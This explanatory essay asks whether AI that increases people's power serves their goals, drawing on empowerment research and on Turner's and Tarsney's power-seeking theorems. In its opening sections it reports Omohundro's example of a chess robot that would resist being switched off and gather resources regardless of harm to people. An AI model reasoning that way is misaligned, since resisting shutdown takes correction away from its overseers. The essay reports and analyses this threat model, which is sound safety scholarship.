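# Does giving people more power serve whatever they want? The instrumental-convergence argument for human empowerment

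## What is the argument for empowering people instead of learning their values?

Human empowerment is a proposed objective for AI systems. A system with this objective tries to increase a person's power, meaning their ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, and lets them decide how to use it. It does this instead of trying to learn what the person values and acting on that. The idea is that power is useful for almost any goal, as money, health and skill are.

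*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that controls four doors. A person wants to go through door C, but the robot does not know this. If the robot guesses B, it opens the wrong door and the person cannot get to C. A robot that increases the person's power does not have to guess, because it opens both B and C. Opening A or D would add nothing, since A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

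Money and skills work in much the same way. An assistant can pay money into someone's account without knowing what they will buy. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, gives high marks to a model that helps a student think a problem through without handing over the answer, partly on the grounds that learning increases a person's ability to shape the future.

Assistants of this kind are goal-agnostic, meaning they use no information about which goal the person has. The dispute is over whether such an assistant can reliably further the person's actual goal.

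### A warning turned round

An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For example, a pianist may have the final goal of playing Schubert well and the instrumental goal of living in a flat with thick walls. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and keeping options open, help with a wide range of final goals.

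AI researchers first took up the thesis as a warning. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro (2007)), where he used "drives" to mean tendencies that an advanced AI system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a lecture on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro (2009)), he gave the example of a robot that cares only about chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. It also has a reason to gather space, time, energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people.

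The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain things make success more likely for agents with very different final goals and circumstances, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) splits this into two claims: Goal Realization, that power helps agents with many different goals, and Goal Pursuit, that such agents will in fact pursue power. The paper argues that Goal Pursuit may be harder to establish. The case for empowering people needs only Goal Realization, because power could help people even if they don't pursue it.

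A similar idea had appeared a little earlier in research on artificial life, as a proposed measure rather than a warning. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure of how well placed an organism is that would apply to every species. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more options. They proposed that the common element is control. They measured it, in bits, as the most information an agent's actions can carry to its own sensors some steps later, though later authors often use future states of the world instead of the sensors. An agent that can reliably choose among four distinguishable outcomes has two bits of control. The paper dealt with an agent's control over its own surroundings and did not consider helping anyone else.

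Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, explicitly turned the warning into a proposal. They grant that many convergent subgoals do harm when a machine pursues them for itself. But they argue that if those subgoals help nearly any agent, a helper that makes them easier for someone else has the best chance of being useful when it knows nothing more about that agent's preferences. They acknowledge that this isn't guaranteed in the worst case. In one of their small test worlds, a "leader" stands on one side of a door and an apple lies on the other. Only the helper can work the switch, and the door stays open only while the helper stands on it. The helper gets no reward for the apple. Its training favours situations from which the leader can reach more states, and opening the door lets the leader reach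 more. Across three environments, helpers trained this way did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better.

Omohundro's chess robot treats power as a means and will give it up whenever that wins more games, whereas an empowering AI has the person's power as its *final* goal. Bostrom closes his paper by warning against relying on an AI that treats people well only because this happens to suit its purposes, since its behaviour would change as soon as circumstances did. That warning doesn't apply to an AI that aims at human power for its own sake. But such an AI's objective gives no weight to whether the person ever uses that power for anything.

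Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, takes the idea furthest. Safe AI, in Cannell's words, "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values"; it needs only to empower people. Cannell's "altruistic empowerment argument" is that at least one of four things must be true:

- Instrumental convergence to empowerment fails in realistic environments.
- An approximate drive toward empowerment is of no use to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as broadly capable as a human being.
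- AGI will not learn models of itself and of others.
- The difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises.

Cannell finds it hard to believe that instrumental convergence fails, that the drive for power is useless, or that AGI will lack such models. Cannell therefore accepts that the selfish and the altruistic machine differ only in whose power they seek, and adds that nearly any technical objection to an AI that empowers people therefore applies equally to an AI that empowers itself.

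If all of that is right, engineers who can build a machine to seek its own power are close to being able to build one that seeks power for people. That would not show that such a machine would serve people well. In a reply beneath the essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes distinguished the claims that an AGI will have a robust concept of empowerment, that some training method will make it want to maximise humanity's empowerment, and that it would be good if it did. Byrnes had doubts about all three, but the third is the one that instrumental convergence has to support. Cannell defends it by arguing that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost all goals converge.

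*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) presents a more guarded version of the argument. Heitzig and Potham's working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach may be enough to make AI systems useful as well as safe. The robot they describe neither knows nor forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It uses a model of how the world works, and of how people would behave *if* they had a given goal, to calculate how many goals a person could attain and how reliably. They offer this approach as something to explore and ask for independent attempts to break it.

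### Why leave the goal out?

The obvious alternative to empowering people is to learn what they want. The standard formal model of this is the assistance game, in which an AI is uncertain about a person's goal, learns about it from their behaviour and acts to further it. Empowerment is attractive mostly because this approach can go wrong in many ways.

People often cannot say what they want. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that human goals can be ambiguous, contradictory or hard to express in full. Observing people only partly solves this, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. Someone who walks to the park every evening may love the park or may be avoiding a flatmate. Heitzig and Potham (2025) call this problem non-identifiability. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, they give it as a reason for not trying to learn goals at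 all, along with the fact that preferences change.

Cannell also worries about change over a much longer timescale. He thinks the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones most likely to drift as humanity develops, so an AI that fixed today's version of them in place could do lasting damage. Byrnes answered that those same values decide whether the far future is worth having. People may be content for them to drift and still care a great deal about how. This seems to reveal a tradeoff in the whole proposal, since leaving values out of the AI's objective avoids specifying them wrongly but also means that nothing in the objective directly protects them.

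A slightly wrong model of someone's goal can also do more harm than having no model. Du and colleagues simulated a person boxed in by four heavy blocks at the centre of a grid, with an assistant that could move the blocks but could not observe which square the person wanted to reach. They ran 100 trials with each kind of assistant.

| Assistant | Person reaches the goal | Average steps when successful |
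|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal included | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The failures happened because the assistant, mistaken or unsure about the goal, put a block on top of it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and they stayed stuck until time ran out. An assistant that raised the person's empowerment would have moved the block away.

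The result is real but narrow. With a short, correct list of candidate goals, inferring the person's goal was just as reliable as empowering them and nearly twice as fast. Every goal was also a square on the grid, and empowerment was measured by counting the distinct positions in which the person and the blocks could end up. The setup therefore defined both goals and power in terms of positions, which is a strong assumption to make about people.

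Another reason to empower people, which would hold even if machines could read goals perfectly, is that it lets them act for themselves. A robot can carry a person down a blocked hallway or clear the hallway so that the person can walk. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) similarly argues that the usual training methods push language-model assistants to finish tasks themselves when they should hand back control at important decisions. The paper describes a coding assistant trained to maximise the user's empowerment, using only existing text and no human feedback. On hard coding problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained simply to imitate examples.

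### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs as follows.

1. Power helps with most goals.
2. Human goals are among those goals.
3. An AI system can measure a person's power and raise it.
4. So an AI system that raises a person's power serves that person, whatever the person wants.

The claim that power helps with most goals is Goal Realization again, and few people reject it outright. But it doesn't follow that power helps with human goals. Most birds can fly, and penguins are birds, but penguins can't fly. For the conclusion to be even probable, human goals have to be *typical* of the goals that "most" refers to, and being among those goals doesn't make them typical.

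The claim about measurement is also open to question. Byrnes remarked that he had no idea how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and took this as a sign that the everyday concept quickly stops being useful in unfamiliar cases. A formula can still be applied in such cases, but it may measure the wrong thing. Klyubin and colleagues describe a creature in a lightless world that can produce a flash its own eyes can see. By their measure, the flash and the eyes are worth keeping, whether or not flashing in the dark is useful in the ordinary sense. So anyone making the argument has to show, for each measure, that the power an AI system measures and increases is the same power that helps with most goals.

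### Four meanings of "serves"

The conclusion is also ambiguous. "Serves" could mean that more power helps with every goal the person might have, with most of them, on average across them, or with the person's actual goal.

To compare these, theorists write a goal as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number, higher for states that fit the goal better. They also need a goal distribution, the weights given to possible goals when counting or averaging over them. Suppose an assistant does not know which of four things a person wants: to become a cook, a nurse or a pilot, or to live close to an ailing mother. It gives the four equal weight. It can give the person some money, leaving their present life as it is, or arrange one of three irreversible moves to a distant city. The numbers are invented, and each is the best score, out of ten, that the person could reach.

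| Possible goal | Today | Money | College | Short course | Flight school |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Nurse | 2 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Pilot | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Near mother | 9 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 3.75 | 4.75 | 5.75 | 3.00 | 4.25 |

Helping with most goals is different from helping on average, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. In the table, money helps with every goal, and college helps with three of the four and gives the best average. The short course also helps with three, but it lowers the average because its one loss outweighs the three small gains. Flight school raises the average but makes three of the four goals harder to reach.

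Now suppose the person wants to be near their mother. College is the best choice on average, but it lowers this person's score from 9 to 3. That college would have suited an aspiring nurse doesn't help them. Only their actual goal matters to them, so the question is when a claim about every goal, most goals or the average across goals implies that their actual goal is served too.

If power helps with every goal, it helps with the person's actual goal, and the assistant doesn't need to know what that goal is. A claim about most goals or the average gives only odds that power will help, and those odds are only as good as the weights assigned to the goals. If the assistant had put a weight of 0.7 on living near the mother and 0.1 on each career, the average for college would have *fallen*, from 6.9 to 4.1. A helper with nothing else to go on can hardly do better than a sensible average, and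 Franzmeyer and colleagues claim no more than that. But to say that power serves "whatever the person wants" is to claim that it helps with every goal.

### Predicting an unknown AI and helping a known human

It is less clear how often a helper has nothing else to go on, and on this question the origin of the thesis counts against the proposal. Bostrom was trying to predict the behavior of machines that do not exist yet, and he lists three ways to do it. If designers can give an AI a particular goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If someone copies a mind from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. The third way, reasoning from convergent instrumental reasons, is available even to an observer who knows "virtually nothing" about the AI's final goals. For that purpose, it is reasonable to start by spreading one's guesses over a huge range of possible goals.

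Bostrom describes human minds as a small, fairly tight cluster in the space of possible minds, in which Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An assistant that averages over the wider space ignores what it could know from its user being human, such as that the user probably cares about particular other people and would rather not be in pain.

A defender can reasonably reply that human goals look similar only when compared with a much wider range of possible goals. Arendt and Hill would usually have wanted different options, and a robot could not have told which ones just from knowing that both were human. On this view, goal-agnostic assistance rests partly on real ignorance of what a particular person wants and partly on a choice to ignore what is known about human goals in general.

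The two jobs also differ in who bears the mistakes. A forecaster does well by being right about most possible AIs, but an assistant with one user has a single actual goal to serve. If that goal is an exception, being right about most other possible goals doesn't help the user. None of this matters when more power helps with every goal, as money did in the table, because the weights then make no difference.

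## When does an extra option help with every goal?

An extra option cannot hurt, whatever the person wants, if they can still attain everything they could before. Suppose someone can go to a concert tonight or stay at home, and a friend offers them a free cinema ticket. They can still go to the concert or stay at home. Options are nested when everything attainable in one situation is also attainable in the other, as here.

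For the proof, let A be the set of outcomes attainable before the extra option is added, let B be a set that contains all of A and perhaps more, and let u be any reward function.

1. Let a be an outcome in A that u scores highest. Because B contains A, a is also in B.
2. So the highest score in B is at least u(a), which is the highest score in A.

This holds for any u, whether the person loves films or loathes them. The argument for empowerment is strongest in this case, because more power serves whatever the person wants.

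### When a person controls only the odds

People can usually only make outcomes more or less likely. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) extends the result to such cases. The paper is about whether AI agents with unknown goals would seek power, but the mathematics applies equally to people.

A decision tree lays out the choices and chance events ahead of someone. Each complete plan through the tree produces a lottery, which is a probability for every final outcome. On Tarsney's account, a position gives more power when it makes a wider range of lotteries available. In the simplest sense, one range is wider than another if it includes every lottery in the other and at least one more.

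Someone has job offers in Leeds and Cardiff, then gets a third in Glasgow. If they score the three cities 9, 5 and 2, their best available score is 9 with or without the Glasgow offer. If they score Glasgow 10 instead, their best available score rises from 9 to 10. An extra option cannot lower the best available score for an expected-utility maximiser, meaning someone who chooses the option with the highest average score, weighted by probability.

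Under Tarsney's Proposition 1, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is more likely than not, but not certain, to choose a position that offers every lottery another does and at least one more. "Randomly drawn" means that the draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no goal and almost never produces an agent who is indifferent to everything. For any added lottery, some way of scoring the outcomes ranks it above everything available before, and so do all sufficiently similar ways, so there is some chance that the agent wants it. Agents who don't want it are indifferent between the two positions and choose at random.

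A stronger relation, interiority, guarantees a strict gain. One can draw the lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle, where each corner represents getting one outcome for certain. Interiority requires the smaller set of lotteries to lie inside the larger one without touching its edge, so the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction.

For example, suppose an employer assigns new staff to the three cities by lot, with a probability of 1/3 each. A new rule lets each person name a city, which raises that city's probability to 1/2 and lowers the other two to 1/4 each. Someone who scores the cities 9, 6 and 3 can raise their expected score from 6 to 6.75 by naming their favorite. In general, the gain is a quarter of the difference between a person's best score and the average of all three, so it is positive unless they score all three cities the same.

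By Proposition 2, any agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the position that is larger by interiority. This is because the agent can always take the best lottery in the smaller set and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger set.

Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may expand someone's lotteries in this way, but admits that saying they help with *any* end takes a good deal of idealisation. Survival and free information fit inclusion more easily, because a living person could do nothing and get roughly the outcomes that their death would have brought, and someone who learns a fact for free can act as if they had never learned it.

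People also like to keep their own options open, and economists have a theory of why. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers someone who chooses a menu now and an item from it later. If people knew exactly what they would want later, they would value a menu only for its best item, so combining two menus would be no better than having the better one. Kreps allowed for people who strictly prefer the combination, and showed that they behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes.

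Suppose a diner has an even chance of wanting fish or meat tomorrow, and scores the dish they want at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. An assistant that doesn't know a person's goal is in a similar position. It can tell that the combined menu is at least as good as either part, but it can't rank fish against meat without weighting the possible goals. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) later extended the theory to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves to fewer options.

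### What the proof takes for granted

The proof is about sets of outcomes, but an assistant gives someone a key, a sum of money or a piece of advice. This enlarges the set of outcomes in the way the proof needs only if four conditions hold, each of which can fail: the option is free, the person chooses well, nobody else reacts to their having it, and choosing is not a burden.

The simplest reason an extra option may not help with every goal is that it costs money. If someone who could already go to a concert tonight buys a £10 cinema ticket to have a second option, they can still go to the concert, but with £10 less, so the original outcome is no longer available. The extra option may still be worth the price. Tarsney points out that when one position beats another by interiority, any agent that isn't wholly indifferent will take some risk to reach it if the risk is small enough, though how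 small it must be depends on the agent's goal.

Suppose a person who asks for the right to name a city might annoy their employer and be sent to the city they like least. Someone who scores the cities 9, 6 and 3 should ask if the risk of this is below 20%, while someone who scores them 9, 9 and 0 should ask only if it is below about 11%. At a risk of 15%, asking is good for the first person and bad for the second, and a goal-agnostic assistant can't tell which of them it is helping.

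An extra option can also hurt someone because of how other people react to it. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, and shows the bet to the seller. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 behind instead of $3,000 ahead, so they would refuse, and the seller does best to accept $16,000. As Schelling puts it, "weakness is often strength". Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that the leaders cannot settle for less.

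The tactic can backfire if the seller commits to $19,000 first or pays the third party to cancel the bet. But when it works, an assistant could cost the buyer up to $4,000 by releasing them from the bet.

This is consistent with the proof, because removing the bet preserves all of the buyer's possible actions but not necessarily all of the outcomes they can attain. Without the bet, the buyer can do everything they could do with it and can also pay $19,000 without a penalty, but they may no longer be able to get the house for $16,000. A measure of power that counts actions would miss this loss. A measure that includes a prediction of the seller's response could detect it, if the prediction is right.

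In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues against the general assumption that more choice is better. According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, he rejects the reasoning that an extra option helps people who want it and does no harm to those who don't, because nobody has to take it.

David Velleman's *Against the Right to Die* draws on Dworkin and Schelling for cases where an option harms someone even though they never make a mistake. A night cashier who can open the safe is worth robbing. Opening it at gunpoint is the right choice, but the cashier would have been safer without that option. Someone invited to dinner can stay away only by refusing, and they may have preferred to be absent without having to refuse. An offer of remedial lessons can shake a capable student's confidence so badly that they come to need them.

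Velleman's own subject is assisted dying. He argues that a patient with a recognised right to die can no longer go on living by default, because other people will see their survival as a choice and may expect them to justify it.

The assistant can't always avoid this harm by asking first. Velleman notes that asking someone whether they want to be invited usually puts them in the same awkward position as inviting them. Sometimes, to avoid it, the assistant has to withhold the option without asking, and for that it has to know something about the person.

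The theorem still holds in this case, because "absent by default" and "absent after refusing" are different outcomes, and the invitation removed the first and added the second. But the more finely we distinguish outcomes, the fewer situations are nested, and the less often the theorem applies.

Choosing can also be a burden in itself. Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) reports that in an experiment by the psychologist Sheena Iyengar, people who chose from six chocolates were more satisfied than people who chose from thirty, but people who got no choice were the least satisfied. According to the magazine Reason (2004), people with the larger selection found choosing harder and more frustrating, yet said they enjoyed it significantly more. Reason attributes the difficulty to the ordinary effort of finding and comparing information.

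*Do we have too much choice?* argues that neither the psychological evidence nor social trends show that people have too much choice, and that further increases would be desirable. The chocolate results are compatible with that, since they suggest that some choice is much better than none, which supports empowerment as a rule of thumb. But a guarantee that extra options help with every goal has to hold in every case, and it seems to fail when the choice grows from six chocolates to thirty.

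### How many options suit someone who makes mistakes?

The remaining condition is that the person chooses well. Heitzig and Potham include human error in their measure of power and use that measure to derive the best number of options for a menu.

Suppose a robot decides how many options, k, to offer someone. Each option leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is one possible goal. The person gives the option they want a weight of e^β and every other option a weight of 1, and picks with probabilities in proportion to the weights. β therefore measures how well they choose. At β = 0 they pick at random. At β = 3 they are about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular one of the others. Their chance of getting what they want is

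p = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

This falls as the menu gets longer. Their power in bits is

log₂(k × p^ζ),

where ζ is a number above 1 that sets how much the measure favours goals the person can attain reliably. To find the best k, one maximises ln k − ζ ln(e^β + k − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ / (e^β + k − 1), which rearranges to

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

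| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the wanted one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 |

A robot that maximised channel-capacity empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues' measure, would offer as many options as it could, because that measure leaves out human error. Heitzig and Potham's robot clearly improves on this by stopping at 19 options.

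But the table also shows that raising even this measure is far from helping with every goal. Suppose the person's goal is one of five already on the menu. If the robot extends the menu to 19, their measured power rises from 1.80 to 2.40 bits, but their chance of getting what they want falls from 83% to 53%, whichever of the five goals they have. The gain comes entirely from the fourteen goals that were previously out of reach. With ζ = 2, a fairly careful chooser always ends up with a menu on which they choose wrongly almost half the time.

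The answer also depends heavily on ζ. At ζ = 3 the best menu has nine or ten options, and at ζ = 1.5 it has 38. Heitzig and Potham argue for ζ = 2 mainly from symmetry. Someone who can choose freely among k outcomes has log₂ k bits of power. If those outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, one could say that nature has all the power, and the person's score should be −log₂ k. Only ζ = 2 gives that result. Their argument leaves out whether people would rather have five options and an 83% chance or 19 options and a 53% chance.

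The model also assumes that every new option is equally distracting, but the distraction depends on how the options are arranged. A person looking up a name in an alphabetical directory makes hardly any more mistakes with ten thousand entries than with a hundred. An assistant might therefore do more good by organising options than by limiting them.

### Is the guarantee trivial?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that some definitions of power, such as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrifice, make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney quotes this charge and concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary, but denies that they are tautologies. They imply that agents may make sacrifices or take risks for power, not just accept it when it requires neither. They also cover several things that people had separately proposed as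 convergent goals, such as survival and information. Idealised results can also be informative, as when economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games, which nobody actually plays.

This seems a fair answer mathematically. But triviality isn't really the problem for human empowerment, since even an obvious guarantee that its help could do no harm would be useful to an assistant. The problem is that each definition of power is limited in when an assistant can use it. Gallow's definition refers to the ends a person actually has, so an assistant would need to know those ends to tell whether it had raised the person's power. Tarsney's relations don't refer to anyone's ends, but they can compare two sets of lotteries only when one contains the other.

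### Why real options are rarely nested

Tarsney accepts that this rarely if ever happens in real choices, because most actions rule out something that another action would have left open. Money spent on a car can't also pay for a course, for example, and a mortgage can rule out a year of travelling. Tarsney notes that pursuing power also has this effect, since in a world like the present one it often means giving up a quiet, private life.

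Assistants face the same limits. The robot with four doors could open both B and C, so the person lost nothing. If it could have held only one door open, it would have had to guess which one the person wanted. In the simulation by Du and colleagues, the assistant moved blocks out of a person's way, but each square it cleared meant covering another.

A weaker guarantee holds when the losses are small. If every old outcome is still attainable in some version that the person scores at most c points lower, their best result can fall by at most c. This probably covers much everyday help, such as clearing a hallway or explaining a form. But c also depends on the goal. A five-minute delay that hardly matters to someone out for a stroll can ruin the evening of someone running for the last train.

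When neither set of options contains the other, an assistant has to weigh the options it would add against those it would remove. Tarsney then defines looser relations that compare sets by their size and shape, regardless of which outcomes they contain. These cover more cases, but they show at most that a randomly drawn goal is more likely to favour the larger set. A particular person's goal may still favour the smaller one.

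## What does "most goals" mean in the theorems about power?

An assistant that closes one option to open another helps a person with some goals and hurts them with others. It could defend this without asking what the person wants, by claiming that the trade helps with *most* goals. But goals are hard to count. As Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence*, for any two actions with different expected consequences, each is better than the other for infinitely many possible goals. Whether the trade helps with "most" goals therefore depends on how we define "most".

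The best-known theorems are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). Like Tarsney's results, they concern AI agents but apply equally to people.

### Power as an average over goals

A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent acting over time. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and usually a reward for being in each state. Turner and colleagues leave out the rewards, so their model describes what the agent could do regardless of what it wanted.

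In their running example, an agent can go left into one room, right into another, or into a dead end, and it can't come back from any of them. The right-hand room has two places, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely. The left-hand room also has two, but the agent can stay in only one of them and must leave the other on the step after it arrives.

Turner and colleagues describe the future each plan leads to by how much time the agent spends in each state. Later time counts for less, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a γ near 1 means a long horizon. With γ = 0.9, staying in one state forever counts as 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 visits.

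An agent in the dead end has only one future, while an agent at either place in the right-hand room has three: it can stay, move to the other place and stay there, or go back and forth forever. The theorems exclude going back and forth because no goal makes it strictly better than staying in whichever place the agent likes more.

For a reward function R, let V\*(s) be the value of the best future available from state s. POWER is then

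POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over a goal distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for where the agent already is, which it can't change. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step, so that POWER doesn't grow without limit as the horizon lengthens.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At the dead end, the agent gets the same reward r at every future step, for a discounted total of γr / (1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor in front, (1 − γ) / γ, gives r. Since r is 1/2 on average, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2.

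In the right-hand room, the agent goes to the better of the two places and stays there. The room's POWER is therefore the average of the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one averages 2/3. In general, a free choice among k lasting places gives a POWER of k / (k + 1). The left-hand room's POWER is between the values for k = 1 and k = 2, at about 0.58 for a long horizon, because the agent can occupy one of its places only every other step.

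These numbers fit the ordinary idea of power, but they depend on the goal distribution, as Turner and colleagues point out. If the only goal in the distribution is to be at the dead end, with a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else, the dead end has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. Both rooms have a POWER of 0 because the agent can't get to the dead end from them.

POWER also assumes the agent finds its best plan. In principle, anyone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a second version, based on the plans an agent knows how to make. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five places, but two are almost impossible to find. With the same uniform rewards, its POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can find the other three places, and 5/6 if it can find all five.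 This version suits people better, and it means an assistant can raise someone's power just by showing them how to reach more options.

### Counting goals by swapping rewards

Some goal distributions give the dead end more POWER. To define the sense in which it has less, Turner and colleagues take the rewards in any goal and swap them between states.

Suppose a school leaver can either become a lighthouse keeper for life or go to a college that trains teachers and nurses. They score the three jobs 9, 5 and 2 in some order, so there are six possible scorings.

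| Lighthouse | Teaching | Nursing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 2 | Lighthouse |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | Lighthouse |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | College |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | College |
| 5 | 2 | 9 | College |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | College |

College is better in four of the six arrangements and worse in the other two, and this holds for any three different scores. By Turner and colleagues' definition, an action is better for most goals if, whatever scores one starts with, it does better than the alternative in at least as many arrangements as it does worse.

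The proof works by pairing the arrangements off.

1. Find a swap of states that turns the smaller set of futures into part of the larger one. Here, one can swap the lighthouse with teaching.
2. Take any arrangement in which the lighthouse wins, and make that swap. Teaching now has the top score, so college wins.
3. Different arrangements remain different after the swap. So every vote for the lighthouse has its own matching vote for college, and college can't lose.

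Nursing then adds more arrangements in which college is the right choice. This goes further than the results about nested options, because lighthouse keeping isn't one of the options that college opens up. But college is the wrong choice in two of the six arrangements, and a person who most wants to keep a lighthouse has one of those two.

Turner and colleagues use this method to show that a state with more options, in this sense, has more POWER under most distributions. They also show that going there is optimal for most goals if the agent can't reach the same futures another way. With a long enough horizon, agents also tend to end up in whichever part of the world has more places to stay. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving leaves thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although most look nothing like the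 game's scoring.

The count gives equal weight to every arrangement of rewards across states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, for instance because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count is a probability only if swapping rewards between states leaves the distribution over goals unchanged. The independent draws met this condition.

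An option can also give more POWER, which is an average over goals, and still be worse for most goals. In another of their examples, an agent that goes north can end up in any of three places, while one that goes north-east can reach only two of them. With uniform rewards, going north gives more POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3). But north-east is better for two-thirds of goals, because going north would be a detour. An assistant that maximised POWER would therefore send people north, which is the longer route for most of them.

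The later *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from perfect planners to any decision procedure you can redirect by changing a setting, such as its goal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) adds that the share of settings favouring power grows with the amount of power at stake.

### Why power can't rank every choice

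Tarsney's looser relations also involve relabelling outcomes. Under "permuted inclusion", one position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's set plus at least one more lottery. By Tarsney's Proposition 3, an agent with a randomly drawn goal is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, but not necessarily more likely.

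To see why, consider an employer with two jobs to offer, each of which sends people to one of three cities by lot. The first job sends them to Leeds with probability 1/2, Cardiff with probability 1/3 and Glasgow with probability 1/6. The other job lets them choose between two lotteries:

- Leeds 1/3, Cardiff 1/2, Glasgow 1/6
- Leeds 1/6, Cardiff 2/3, Glasgow 1/6

If Leeds and Cardiff trade places, the first job's lottery becomes one of these two, so the job that offers a choice gives more power. Yet everyone who prefers Leeds to Cardiff will take the first job, and everyone who prefers Cardiff will take the other. A random goal is equally likely to favor either job. The extra lottery doesn't change this, because it benefits only people who would have taken that job anyway.

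Proposition 4 uses a stricter relation, "permuted interiority", in which the relabelled copy must lie inside the larger set without touching its edge. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the larger set, but not certain to. As Tarsney notes, someone may prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to a free choice between two others, if they like both of the coin-toss outcomes more.

A measure that could rank *any* two positions would be more useful. Tarsney considers one that takes every possible event, finds the highest probability with which the person could make it happen, and averages the results. But Proposition 5 shows that neither this measure nor any other complete ranking can ensure that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position under every symmetric goal distribution. A distribution is symmetric if swapping scores between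 outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely.

Suppose the employer now has four cities, including Norwich. An assistant can get someone the right to veto one city, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Or it can get them the right to name a favourite, which gives that city a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. Some people score one city 0 and the other three 1, while others want only one city, which they score 1, and score the rest 0.

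| Person | Expected score with a veto | Expected score with a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Content with all but one city | 1 | 5/6 |
| Wants only one city | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tarsney calls such agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". Easy-to-please agents mostly want protection from the few things they would hate, and hard-to-please agents want a better chance at the few things they would love. Neither group needs to favour any particular city. The odd one out can be Leeds, Cardiff, Glasgow or Norwich with equal probability, so both goal distributions are symmetric, and yet they give opposite answers. (Strictly, Tarsney's random agents must have some chance of having any goal, but adding a tiny weight for all the other goals barely changes the result.)

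The veto is better exactly when the person's two middle-ranked cities have a higher total score than their best and worst cities combined. If the four scores are independent uniform draws, as in the POWER example, this happens half the time, and the two rights have the same average value of 0.6. To choose between them, an assistant would have to know something about how people's scores tend to be spaced, even if it didn't know which cities they liked.

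POWER ranks all states by giving each one a number, but only after someone has chosen the goal distribution. A person who could bring about almost any outcome at will would have little to gain from being in any other state, so Tarsney's result matters less when near-absolute power is on offer, though few assistants will be able to offer it.

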